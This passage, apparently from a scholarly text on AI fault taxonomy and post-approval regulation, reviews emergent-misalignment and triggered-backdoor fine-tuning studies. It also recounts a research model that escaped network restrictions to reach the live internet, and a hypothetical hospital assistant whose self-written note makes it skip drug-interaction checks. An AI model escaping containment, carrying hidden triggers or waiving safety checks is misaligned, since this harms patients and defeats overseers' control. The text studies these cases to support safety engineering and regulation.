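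Faults introduced by the two repairs would fall into different categories of the taxonomy. Restoring old weights is maintenance, so a fault introduced that way would be a development fault. A badly worded system prompt on a running service looks more like a configuration fault, which is operational. Yet both changes had the same purpose and reached the same users within two days of each other.

Going back to the old version did not change the training process, so the same rewards could have produced the same result again. OpenAI therefore also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and announce small updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected users to notice little difference.

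### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

The GPT-4o update changed the kind of behaviour that its new reward concerned. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment* in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They first reported it in February 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*.

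Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw, given without warning or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of similar tasks. But when users asked about other things, it also praised Nazi ideology, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that someone tired of their husband hire a killer. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model and about 50% from a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the choice of questions matters, because the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

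Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. This comparison is the most informative because the code is identical and only the apparent intention behind it differs. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

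In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The models were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. This update introduced a dormant fault with a precise activation pattern, which an acceptance test without the trigger would never reveal.

Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't seem to serve any goal. The training also rewarded bad code, whereas goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback. But in both cases, the training data don't determine which of two things the model learns. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fit the 6,000 examples, just as "go right" and "go to the coin" both fitted the CoinRun levels. Betley and colleagues also concede that answers to odd questions may be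 a poor guide to how much harm a model would do in practice.

### A new fault or one left by earlier training

Six thousand examples are very few compared with the pretraining data, so the harmful character may already have been in the model and fine-tuning may only have brought it out. Strictly, fine-tuning can't *activate* a fault, because an activation pattern is an input to a system and fine-tuning changes the system itself. But the original model may still have contained a dormant fault that some ordinary prompt could have activated, or it may have contained only something that made a fault easy to introduce.

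Nadaf provides the most direct evidence that something was there beforehand. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that already had its usual post-training. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, differences in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas and found that the differences lay in largely the same directions, with 657 times the overlap expected from random directions.

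Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning. If $h$ is the activity at some point in the network and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions, the network continues with

$$h' = h - UU^{T}h.$$

This intervention reduced the share of misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding activity in the identified directions to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

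This shows that the harmful fine-tuning relied on something already in the model, but not that the model contained a dormant fault. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, and Nadaf could make it misbehave only by altering its internal activity, which an ordinary user can't do. A model presumably also needs to represent reckless speakers to write a villain's lines or recognise bad advice.

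The study is also limited to one model. That model had already gone through post-training, so the directions may not come from pretraining. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf's own versions of the insecure-code experiment didn't reproduce the most important comparison, because misaligned answers were no rarer when the same code was presented as educational (4.5–8.0%) than when it was not (1.8–5.2%).

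In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining of a small model to see how it affects the spread of misalignment. They used an artificial language in which each task had two coherent kinds of answer, one of which they arbitrarily called misaligned. They pretrained the model on both kinds, trained it to give the aligned kind everywhere, and then retrained it to give the misaligned kind in one task and one subject area. When the retrained task was hard, a larger share of misaligned answers in pretraining made the misalignment spread further. The same final training can thus have different effects depending on earlier training, although neither kind of answer was actually harmful.

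Zhang and colleagues studied larger models and used a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This explained 20–50% of the variation across questions. The rest must have other sources, and they note that fine-tuning the same starting model on different data gave different results.

A competing explanation is that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training and exposes habits from pretraining. Betley and colleagues have good evidence that this can't be the full explanation. They fine-tuned a *base model*, which has had pretraining but no safety training to lose. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, and did so much less often after training on secure code. They warn that the exact rates are uncertain because the model answered everything in code, which makes it hard to tell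 insecure code from a misaligned answer.

Learning to write bad code would satisfy the training data, so it is unclear why a model learns to be harmful in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research that found the general solution to be more stable than the narrow one and to fit the data with lower loss. That would make emergent misalignment another case of inductive bias, like an agent's preference for colour over shape. But as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

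The same work describes how models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. If fine-tuning merely brought out a single harmful character already in the model, the results should be more alike. Nadaf did find that separately trained models shared a direction almost exactly, but those models had all learned from bad advice of some kind.

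Two experiments would help to settle whether fine-tuning introduces the fault or activates one that was already there. One is to apply the same fine-tuning to large models with different pretraining, as Askin and colleagues did on a small scale. The other is to search thoroughly for ordinary prompts that make the original model misbehave in the same way. If such prompts exist, the original model had a dormant fault. Present evidence better supports the view that fine-tuning introduces the fault and that earlier training makes it easy to introduce. When one company does both kinds of training, both are part of development, so the fault is clearly a development fault.

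The distinction matters more for repair. Askin and colleagues reversed the effect in 7–14 billion parameter models by training them further on aligned answers, which worked with almost any task and subject. Nadaf tried three methods of directly editing a fine-tuned model's weights to remove the disposition, and all of them failed. These results are compatible if retraining changes how readily a model uses the underlying structure without deleting it. In that case, each later update could bring the problem back.

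### Fine-tuning by a customer

The company that fine-tunes a model is often not the one that made it. Suppose an insurer pays to fine-tune a developer's model on its own past letters to customers, and many of those letters contain bad advice. This fine-tuning belongs to both the operational and development phases. The developer correctly classifies the letters as user input to a service in operation, and the insurer correctly classifies them as development material for a chatbot it is still building.

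| System boundary | Fine-tuning is | The bad letters are | The tendency to generalise broadly is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's fine-tuning service | Operation | An external fault | Possibly a vulnerability |
| The insurer's chatbot | Development | The source of a development fault | A property of a bought-in component |

As with online learners, whether the tendency is a vulnerability depends on what the developer promised to handle. A developer who invites customers to upload narrow data can hardly treat a bad letter as an extraordinary event, but might reasonably treat thousands of deliberately harmful letters as one.

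This arrangement also leaves a gap in testing. The developer tested the original model, and the insurer will probably test whether its chatbot writes good letters. Neither test covers what the fine-tuned model does on other tasks. The insecure-code model could have passed a check that it still refuses harmful requests, and a customer who wanted a coding assistant would have had little reason to ask it about marriage. Screening the uploaded data won't catch every problem either because, as Betley and colleagues warn, data can cause harmful behavior without containing examples of it.

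In experiments with ordinary language, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. A customer who fine-tunes a model to give medical advice should therefore check its financial advice before its summaries of medical papers. Some prompts also leave less room than others for a coherent harmful answer, so a test set of arithmetic questions would miss most of the misalignment.

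A fault can also enter through a tool. Many developers use a "teacher" model to help train a "student" model. Askin and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's misalignment from harmless prompts, even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only supplies the probabilities it assigns to the student's words. In their experiments, the student and the teacher started from the same model. A customer who inspected every line of the training text would find nothing wrong with it. Avižienis and colleagues list faulty tools as a source of development faults, but engineers normally expect a faulty tool to leave a visible mark on its output.

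When a developer updates a model that a customer's product calls over the internet, the update is development for the developer, but for the customer it is a change in a service that a finished product depends on. If the product then fails, the customer has suffered an external operational fault despite changing nothing. The customer can prevent this by requesting a fixed version, but only for as long as the developer keeps that version available. Regulators also have to draw a line between development and operation when they decide who is responsible for a modified system.

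### Action in the world before acceptance

Development and operation can also overlap before release, because models that learn by acting can affect the world while they are still in training. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues describes how a development environment introduces faults into a system, but not how an unfinished system might harm its surroundings. Its term *development failures* refers to projects that run out of money or fall hopelessly behind schedule.

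OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring.

A more serious case followed on 20 September. A research model in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI's *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk was acceptable, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, evaluation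 and use of tools for its most capable models. Training stayed suspended for the rest of the month, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

OpenAI also decided not to train that model further, although the reward had correctly penalised its behaviour. More training might have removed the behaviour, but OpenAI chose not to rely on that. It rejected this version during development, long before any decision about release.

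This incident involved two systems. One was the research infrastructure, which was already in use and whose service included containing models. The gap in its restrictions was a fault, the model's attempt was an external fault that exploited the gap, and the breach was a service failure. The other system was the model, which had no users yet and so had no service to fail at, though its conduct was still evidence about its weights. The taxonomy can describe the incident this way, provided that developers hold their laboratories to the same standards as their products.

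OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides acceptance into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

| Stage | What the model does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and takes tests in isolated environments | Mainly isolation and monitoring, because its alignment is least certain |
| Internal deployment | Helps employees with practical work | More reliance on alignment and controls in the surrounding system |
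| External deployment | Serves people and organisations outside | The same, with broader access |

When a system is accepted more than once, the phase of a fault depends on which acceptance an investigator is considering. If someone gives a model excessive permissions while employees are using it, and the mistake carries over into the public product, it is an operational fault of the internal system and a development fault of the public one. The boundary between development and operation was already unclear in GPT-4o's 2025 user trial, because people were using a version that OpenAI had not yet accepted for general release.

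OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. People would then decide on acceptance repeatedly during training. OpenAI admits that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its own experience supports this, because the breach of 20 September began with a false assumption in a safety case.

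Isolation also has drawbacks. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using stored web pages and simulated sites. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether the safety benefits would justify the burden if only one company cut itself off, since its research teams might have to work inside the data centres. That objection is now somewhat weaker, because Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

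Less obviously, isolation also widens the gap between training and use. A stored page doesn't change in response to what the model does, and the model can't hurt a stranger through it. A model could therefore learn to act carelessly in training without losing reward, then do the same on the live internet. The review before staff use needs to test how the model treats systems and people it has reason to believe are real.

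## Standards and laws for systems that change after approval

OpenAI reviews a model again at each stage of wider use, but most rules for safety-critical products rely on a single approval before use, on the assumption that the product will not change afterward. For learned systems, some regulators forbid later changes to keep that assumption true. Others approve changes in advance, ask whether a change creates a new system, or hold whoever controls the product liable.

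A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. A hospital uses an AI assistant with frozen weights to process medication orders. During a batch of saline refills, a nurse tells the assistant to stop asking for confirmation, and it saves a note for later sessions: "Refills are routine; process them without checks." A month later, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin starts an antibiotic that strengthens the drug's effect. The assistant refills the warfarin without running its usual interaction check, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. Some agents in *The Memory Trap* applied harmless remarks too broadly in much the same way.

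An engineer can trace this fault to a disposition in the weights, but a regulator also has to decide whether the assistant that harmed the patient was still the approved system.

### Freezing the model in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is early, non-binding guidance. It covers models that learn offline and are "frozen" at the time of approval, but excludes online learning.

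Conventional aviation software gets approval partly because engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network this way. Engineers also normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but in a neural network every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can therefore reach 100% coverage.

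EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, which requires evidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model generalises well enough. The applicant must define the operational design domain and show that the data represent it. If someone finds a wrong learned objective, this approach treats it as a development error.

Aviation engineers also give each component an assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic down to D for those with minor effects. Because experience with machine learning is limited, EASA will at first accept supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, only at level C or below. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing an industry standard with similar limits. The table compares EASA's paper with a draft that their committee presented in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

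| | EASA, 2024 | Draft industry standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during operation | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training methods | Supervised and unsupervised | Supervised |
| Most critical airborne component (A is highest) | C | C |
| Most critical air traffic software (1 is highest) | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows give EASA's limits for supervised models. Going by these texts, a developer could follow the draft standard and still produce air traffic software that EASA would not yet accept.

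Neither text was final by the autumn of 2026. The committee had aimed to publish its standard in June, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in an annual report from that month. EASA issued its first formal proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and the agency had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

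In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human involvement. Developers can train a model with reinforcement learning and then freeze it, so this addition does not by itself permit learning in flight. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA states that certified environments do not permit online learning during operation. Developers must train offline, introduce each new version through a documented change process, and monitor the system in service for declining performance.

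The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction, separating "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Its first approvals will cover only models that are not updated after deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA agreed on the evidence needed to show that the network complies with existing rules.

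This shows that a regulator can work out how to assess a frozen network, but it was an easy case. The function is at level D, the pilot makes the decision, and engineers could compare the network with the conventional algorithm it stands in for. Most of what a general assistant does has no such reference.

Freezing a model's weights ensures that test results describe the weights in use, but it does not correct a wrong objective that those weights already contain. The CoinRun agent, for example, had frozen weights when it ran past the coin. Changes to the system around the model may also need review, even when the weights stay the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that moving an approved model to different hardware requires an analysis of which evidence still holds.

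SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This works well for tracking versions, but a model's qualification means little without a record of the conditions it covers.

The hospital assistant would pass a literal test of whether its model is frozen. An aviation authority would have good reason to examine more than the model, since EASA's guidance applies to the whole AI-based system and the industry draft allows only "non-adaptive" machine learning. An assistant that rewrites its own instructions is adaptive in the ordinary sense. Its maker could serve the purpose of the freeze by clearing the notes after every session, or by having staff approve a fixed set of notes that the assistant cannot edit. Either change would have prevented the accident, but would also have removed most of what makes memory useful.

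### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software often want to retrain it as they collect data from more hospitals and patients. In the United States, they must normally send a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can now authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

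In its guidance for AI-enabled software, first finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The examples in the table apply these parts to the hospital assistant.

| Part of the plan | Contents | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether it happens automatically, and whether it reaches every device or only some | Retrain quarterly on newly reported drug interactions |
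| Modification protocol | How the maker will handle data, retrain, test against acceptance criteria, and release updates | Release only if the new version catches 95% of serious interactions in a fixed test set |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the maker will limit the risks | Weigh missed interactions against needless alerts |

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Turning the interaction checker into a tool that diagnoses infections would need a new submission.

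OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked harmless. Assessing changes together as well as separately addresses this weakness. A plan also records which data the learning procedure must handle and which results are acceptable. An engineer needs this information to judge an online learner.

However, the protocol can catch only what its tests measure. Suppose every serious interaction in the fixed test set involves a patient over 60. A retrained model could learn to flag interactions only in older patients, score 100%, and be deployed to every hospital under a valid plan. As with the coin in CoinRun, the remedy is more variety, which here means including young patients with serious interactions. An FDA reviewer who reads the plan in advance could ask for them.

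An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, almost three years before Congress passed section 515C. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA singled out the device for using a plan for later changes. For this type of device, the FDA requires a protocol that states how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety. The protocol must also give the metrics and acceptance criteria for testing smaller changes.

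Authorisation is evidence that reviewers found a plan adequate, but not that patients are safer. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would have to compare recalls and injuries for devices updated under a plan with those for devices whose updates went through new submissions. They would also need to allow for the likelihood that makers write plans mainly for predictable, low-risk changes.

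In the hospital case, the maker never planned the note, so a plan for quarterly retraining wouldn't cover it. It is doubtful whether the note counts as a modification of the device. The maker could say that the device already saved notes when the FDA authorised it. On that view, the note is ordinary use, and the original review should have examined the memory feature.

The guidance offers a better route, because a plan can include automatic changes that differ between sites. A maker could describe saved notes as such changes. Nobody could test each note before it took effect, but the maker could test how the assistant writes and uses notes. The acceptance criterion might be that the assistant never skips an interaction check because of a note after a harmless history such as the saline refills.

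### When a change makes a new system

The strictest requirements of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to *high-risk* systems, such as AI for recruitment and certain AI in medical devices. The provider, usually the developer, must complete a *conformity assessment* before placing such a system on the market. After a *substantial modification*, that assessment no longer counts, and Article 43(4) requires a new one.

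Article 3(23) defines that term. Let $P$ mean that the provider foresaw or planned the change in the first assessment, $C$ that the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, and $M$ that it modifies the intended purpose. On the most natural reading, a change made after release is substantial if

$$\neg P \land (C \lor M).$$

| Change after release | Planned? | Effect | New assessment? |
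|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining within documented limits | Yes | Accuracy varies as expected | No |
| A redesigned menu | No | None on compliance or purpose | No |
| An update that makes the system less accurate than the Act requires | No | Affects compliance | Yes |
| Use of a scheduling tool to rank job applicants | No | Changes the purpose | Yes |

For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) adds that a change is not substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plans, but the documentation is part of an assessment that in many cases providers carry out themselves. In those cases, the quality of the plan depends heavily on the provider's imagination and candour.

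The definition covers only changes to the system itself. If Alice's scheduler had been a high-risk system, the pandemic would not have triggered a new assessment, because nobody modified the scheduler. Article 72 of the Act addresses such cases by requiring providers to monitor their systems after release and check whether they still comply. A provider who discovers a problem this way has to correct it, and the correction may itself be a substantial modification.

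Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as a hospital, becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, as long as the system is still high-risk. General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as a rough test for them. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

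That threshold is a poor guide to whether a modification has changed a model's behaviour or introduced a new fault. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, which must have taken a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A customer who did the same would not normally become the provider of a new general-purpose model, although tests of the original would reveal little about the modified model's behaviour. But the threshold is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for large developers.

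The timetable has also changed. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start for most high-risk duties and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus amendment, with final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The current consolidated Regulation contains the dates that apply to providers. Even on the original timetable, the main duties would have applied for only four months by December 2026, too short a time to show whether the rule on modifications works.

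The Act treats aviation separately by amending the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA (2026) is turning the high-risk requirements into specifications for aircraft and air traffic systems. EASA's ban on learning in operation is stricter than the Act's general approach, which allows continued learning under requirements meant to control its effects.

One of those controls, Article 15(4), fits the hospital assistant well. It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for later operations, which the Act calls a *feedback loop*. The assistant's note was an output of one session and an input to the next. It is debatable whether the note was "biased", since the drafters probably had unfair treatment in mind, but it did push later decisions towards skipping checks.

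Lawyers would also have to decide whether an assistant with frozen weights continues to learn. Recital 128, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. An assistant that saves notes does this, and the Act does not define learning as a change in weights.

Suppose the hospital assistant is a high-risk system that continues to learn. If the provider documented the memory feature, assessed it and set limits on what notes could change, a note within those limits would not be a substantial modification. The warfarin note would fall outside any sensible limit. Under a literal reading, it could count as an unplanned change that affects compliance, so the assistant would need a new conformity assessment because of one sentence it wrote in its own notes. With thousands of users, the provider could face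 thousands of such changes.

Authorities are unlikely to apply the rule that way. A more workable reading is that the provider's original assessment was inadequate because it covered a system with memory but did not examine what memory could do. This agrees with the engineering view that the note is an error and the fault dates from development. It also gives the provider a reason to keep good logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events that help identify substantial modifications, and investigators could not explain the missing check without knowing what the notes contained at the time.

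### Following control after release

A patient who has suffered a bleed may care more about who will pay than about whether the assistant needed a new assessment. The EU's Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was negligent. It explicitly includes software and covers products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

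A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This legal term differs from *fault* in dependability engineering, because a program can contain many harmless faults without being defective. The injured person generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, Article 10 allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, including certain cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

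Manufacturers have long had a defence based on a distinction similar to the one between development and operational faults. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market, or that it arose later. This defence suits a ladder that rusts in a customer's garden better than it suits software, which the manufacturer may keep changing for years.

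Article 11(2) removes the defence when the cause is within the manufacturer's control and is software (including updates), a lack of updates needed for safety, a related service such as a live traffic feed for a navigation system, or a substantial modification. Control includes making a change, consenting to one, or simply being able to supply updates.

| Origin of the danger | Can the manufacturer argue that the defect arose later? |
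|---|---|
| The weights it released | No, because the defect was there from the start |
| An update it supplied in the third year | No |
| A missing safety update that it could have supplied | No |
| Fine-tuning by a customer without its consent | Possibly |

If a manufacturer can still update a product, this defence therefore no longer depends on the phase in which the defect arose. For example, a self-driving car might encounter a type of road sign introduced two years after the car was sold. An engineer might call this an operational fault, since nobody could have included the sign in training. But if the car is unsafe without an update that the manufacturer could have sent, the manufacturer cannot defend itself on the ground that the sign was introduced after the sale. The Directive doesn't itself create a duty to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply one may have to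 pay compensation if somebody gets hurt as a result.

Article 7 also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects its safety. The reason, given in a recital, is that people can legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This goes further than the standard that judges an online learner by the histories its developers promised to handle. Manufacturers get little protection from showing that a user taught the system something strange, although courts still have to ask what safety people were entitled to expect.

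A manufacturer also has a defence under Article 11(1)(e) if scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It is not enough that the manufacturer itself was unaware of the defect. This defence might cover a wrong objective that no available method could reveal. But it is hard to argue that a fault was undiscoverable once researchers have published an easy-to-run test for that type of fault. EU countries can also restrict this defence in national law.

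In the hospital case, the manufacturer could argue that the note did not exist on the day of sale. This argument is unlikely to succeed if the manufacturer runs the assistant on its own servers. The danger came from software that it could have updated at any time, so the later-defect defence is not available. It also could not easily claim that the problem was undiscoverable, because *The Memory Trap* described a way to test for it.

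The result is less certain if the hospital runs a copy on an isolated computer that the manufacturer can't reach, and the manufacturer had no further part in changing it. The manufacturer could then in principle use the defence, but the dispute would again be about whether the defect arose in development or in operation. The patient would argue that the tendency to turn a remark into a dangerous rule was already in the weights at release, while the manufacturer would argue that the defect was the note, which was added after release.

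Experiments could help a court decide whether the defect was present at release. If copies of the original assistant write similar notes after similar remarks, and then skip similar checks, it probably was. If they do so only after someone edits the memory by hand, the manufacturer has a better case. The hospital should save a copy of the note before deleting it, because the note and the logs are the best evidence of what happened.

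The Directive leaves out many of the harms that learned objectives can cause. It covers death, injury, damage to certain property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. The owner of the agent in *The Memory Trap* that sent $1.2 million to an unverified account would have no claim under these rules, though contract law might help. The Directive applies only to products released after 9 December 2026, so no court had used it to decide a case by that date.

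### Keeping the argument for safety current

Road-vehicle standards aim to identify dangerous conditions before they cause accidents, whereas liability rules allocate the cost afterwards. Under ISO 21448, the source of Burton's terms for a model's insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, manufacturers should watch for new triggering conditions once vehicles are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this standard and an older one on malfunctions to AI in vehicles, and includes guidance on measures during operation. Under both standards, what engineers learn after release is a reason to revisit their original conclusions. Neither standard is a law, and ISO/PAS 8800 has had little time to affect accident rates.

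Those conclusions usually take the form of an *assurance case*, a category that includes safety cases like OpenAI's. Most assurance cases describe the system at one moment. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it. They say that a system that learns in use has internal drift, like a sensor that slowly loses accuracy. In both cases, the evidence gradually stops matching the system in use.

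A small calculation shows why upkeep is hard. Suppose the hospital's assurance case includes the claim that the assistant skips an interaction check in fewer than one order in 1,000. If testers see no skipped checks in $n$ independent trials, they can support this claim with 95% confidence once

$$0.999^{n} \leq 0.05,$$

which requires 2,995 trials. After an update, they have to repeat the trials unless they can show that the old results still apply. Notes make this worse. If 400 nurses each have their own, testing every version of the assistant would take almost 1.2 million trials, and the results would go out of date with the next note. It makes more sense to test the assistant on a sample of histories and to monitor what it does with the real ones.

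*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes software to manage this work. Labels connect each claim in the assurance case to its evidence and to monitors on the running system. The software reopens a claim if a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or if confidence in the claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to regenerate first based on its cost and importance for safety.

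For the hospital assistant, one assumption might be that no note waives an interaction check. A monitor could compare each refill with the record of completed checks. It would have raised an alarm at the first refill without a completed check, perhaps weeks before the warfarin order, and reopened the claim that the assistant was safe to use unsupervised. This works only if the assurance case already contains that claim and somebody thought to monitor skipped checks.

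The evidence for this approach is still limited. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design-time part of their framework and demonstrated it on an imaginary robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The monitoring and updating stages remain proposals. Abeywickrama and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors, and that analyses of changes tend to be too pessimistic. Excessive pessimism is safe in principle, but it makes each update more expensive, which gives developers a reason to delay repairs.

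Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want engineers to version the assurance documents along with the model, its data and its operating conditions. They still list certification across a system's whole life as an open research problem. Their agenda therefore relies more on surrounding the model with simpler components that engineers can verify than on proving the model itself safe. These components include the kind of monitor and fallback program that Delseny and colleagues recommend.

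The hospital could apply this idea without waiting for the research by moving the interaction check from the assistant to the pharmacy's ordinary software. That software would run the check on every order and block any that failed. The assistant might still write the same careless note, but its notes could no longer turn off the check.
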